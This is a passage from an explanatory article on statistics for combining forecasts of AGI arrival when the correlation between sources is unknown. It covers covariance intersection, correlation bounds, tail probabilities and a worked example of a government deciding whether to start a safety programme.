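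For a single quantity, the method never gives a smaller variance than the best source has. The formula makes 1/V a weighted average of 1/V₁ and 1/V₂, so V lies between V₁ and V₂. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, suggests choosing ω to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. Here that means setting ω to 1, which keeps the 2036 forecast and ignores the other. If five sources each have a standard deviation of 10 years, the combined forecast also has a standard deviation of 10 years. Without information about dependence, a forecaster can't be sure that consulting more sources has reduced her uncertainty.

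The method is more useful when the sources estimate several quantities and each source is more accurate about different ones. Suppose two groups each estimate the compute that AGI requires and the compute that will be available. The first group's errors have standard deviations of 0.5 orders of magnitude for the requirement and 1 for availability, and the second group's are the reverse. Each group's two errors are independent of each other, but nobody knows how one group's errors relate to the other's.

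If the forecaster uses either group's figures alone, the gap between the two quantities has a standard deviation of 1.12 orders of magnitude. If she takes each quantity from the group that estimates it better, the standard deviation could be as high as 1, because the two errors might reinforce each other. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives the better estimate of each quantity a weight of 80% and the worse one 20%. The standard deviation of the gap is then at most 0.89, whatever the correlation between the groups, so in this case she can be sure that combining the sources has helped.

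### What a rough idea of the correlation is worth

Forecasters usually know something about the dependence between forecasts. Someone who has traced several forecasts to the same growth rate and benchmark can rule out independence, and she can also rule out perfect correlation if some of them use evidence that the others lack. The table shows how such knowledge narrows the range for the average of five unbiased sources, each with a standard deviation of 10 years.

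| What the forecaster knows about ρ | Standard deviation of the average (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 10 |
| It is not negative | 4.5 to 10 |
| It is between 0.3 and 0.8 | 6.6 to 9.2 |
| It is between 0.5 and 0.7 | 7.7 to 8.7 |

For a simple average of equally accurate sources, only the mean correlation between pairs matters, so the pairs don't all need to have the same correlation. A range of 0.3 to 0.8 is vague, but it still rules out the 4.5 years she would get by assuming independence.

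A modest change in the standard deviation can greatly change the probability of an extreme date. If the average date is 2036 and the errors follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 6.6 years gives a 1.7% chance that AGI arrives after 2050, while 9.2 years gives 6.3%. She should therefore report a range for the probability she needs as well as for the standard deviation.

The range for the standard deviation holds whatever form the dependence takes, but those tail probabilities assume that the sources' errors jointly follow a bell curve, and the tails could be heavier if they don't. Even with perfect correlation, the average date has only a 5% chance of being more than 16.4 years too early. Other forms of dependence could raise the 16.4 years, but never above 20.6 years, the average size of each source's worst 5% of errors in that direction. Franke and Stolz (2009), in *A duality approach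 to the worst case value at risk*, derived limits on the worst percentile of a sum of two risks when the analyst knows their covariance but nothing else about their dependence.

### Are the limits too wide to use?

One objection is that a decision maker can do little with a median of "5 to 15 years". The worst cases can also be implausible. The 19-year total requires the two delays to be long at the same time but offset each other exactly within that group, and it is hard to think of anything that would cause this. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) likewise shows that covariance intersection can give a very conservative bound, and proposes instead looking for the best estimate under the least favourable correlation.

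The objection is fair if someone presents the worst case as a forecast. But in the data centre example, ordinary causes could produce most of the difference between independence and the worst case. The delays could be almost perfectly correlated if the same understaffed local authority handles both applications, and perfect correlation would raise the 90th percentile from 15.5 to 18 years. Only the increase from 18 to 19 years depends on the strange arrangement. A developer who rejects 19 years as far-fetched still has no reason to go back to 15.5.

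Ferson and colleagues reply that analysts usually work in the wrong order, assuming independence at the start and changing this only if they find evidence against it. They would have analysts start with no assumption about dependence and narrow the limits as they find evidence. If the result is too uncertain to support a decision, that is a reason to collect more data. They admit that partial information often narrows the limits only slightly. This weakens their case somewhat, because an analyst may collect a lot of data on correlations and still have wide limits.

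The analyst can at least find out which data would help most. When she adds quantities, a correlation of ρ between two of them adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance of the total, where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The same formula applies when she multiplies factors, because their logarithms add. Suppose she multiplies three factors whose errors have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, the product has a standard deviation of 0.71 orders of magnitude. Perfect correlation between the two large errors would raise it to 1, while perfect correlation between a large error and the small one would raise it only to 0.78. She should therefore study how the two large errors are related, and can probably ignore the other correlations.

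Dependence doesn't affect the average of a sum, which is always the sum of the averages, so anyone who needs only the expected total delay can ignore it. Ferson and colleagues point out that dependence also usually doesn't matter if one of the two quantities is known only to lie within a range, with no probabilities attached. The limits already allow for every value in that range, so learning more about that quantity is more urgent than learning about the dependence.

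A rough range for the correlation ρ may also be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government will start an expensive safety programme if there is at least a 15% chance that AGI arrives before 2030. Its five sources give an average date of 2036, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years. If its analysts assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance is 9%, and the government does not start the programme. If they instead assume only that ρ is between 0.3 and 0.8, the chance is between 18% and 26%, so the government should start the programme whichever value is right. If the threshold were 20%, the decision would depend on whether ρ is above about 0.39, and the analysts could concentrate on that question.
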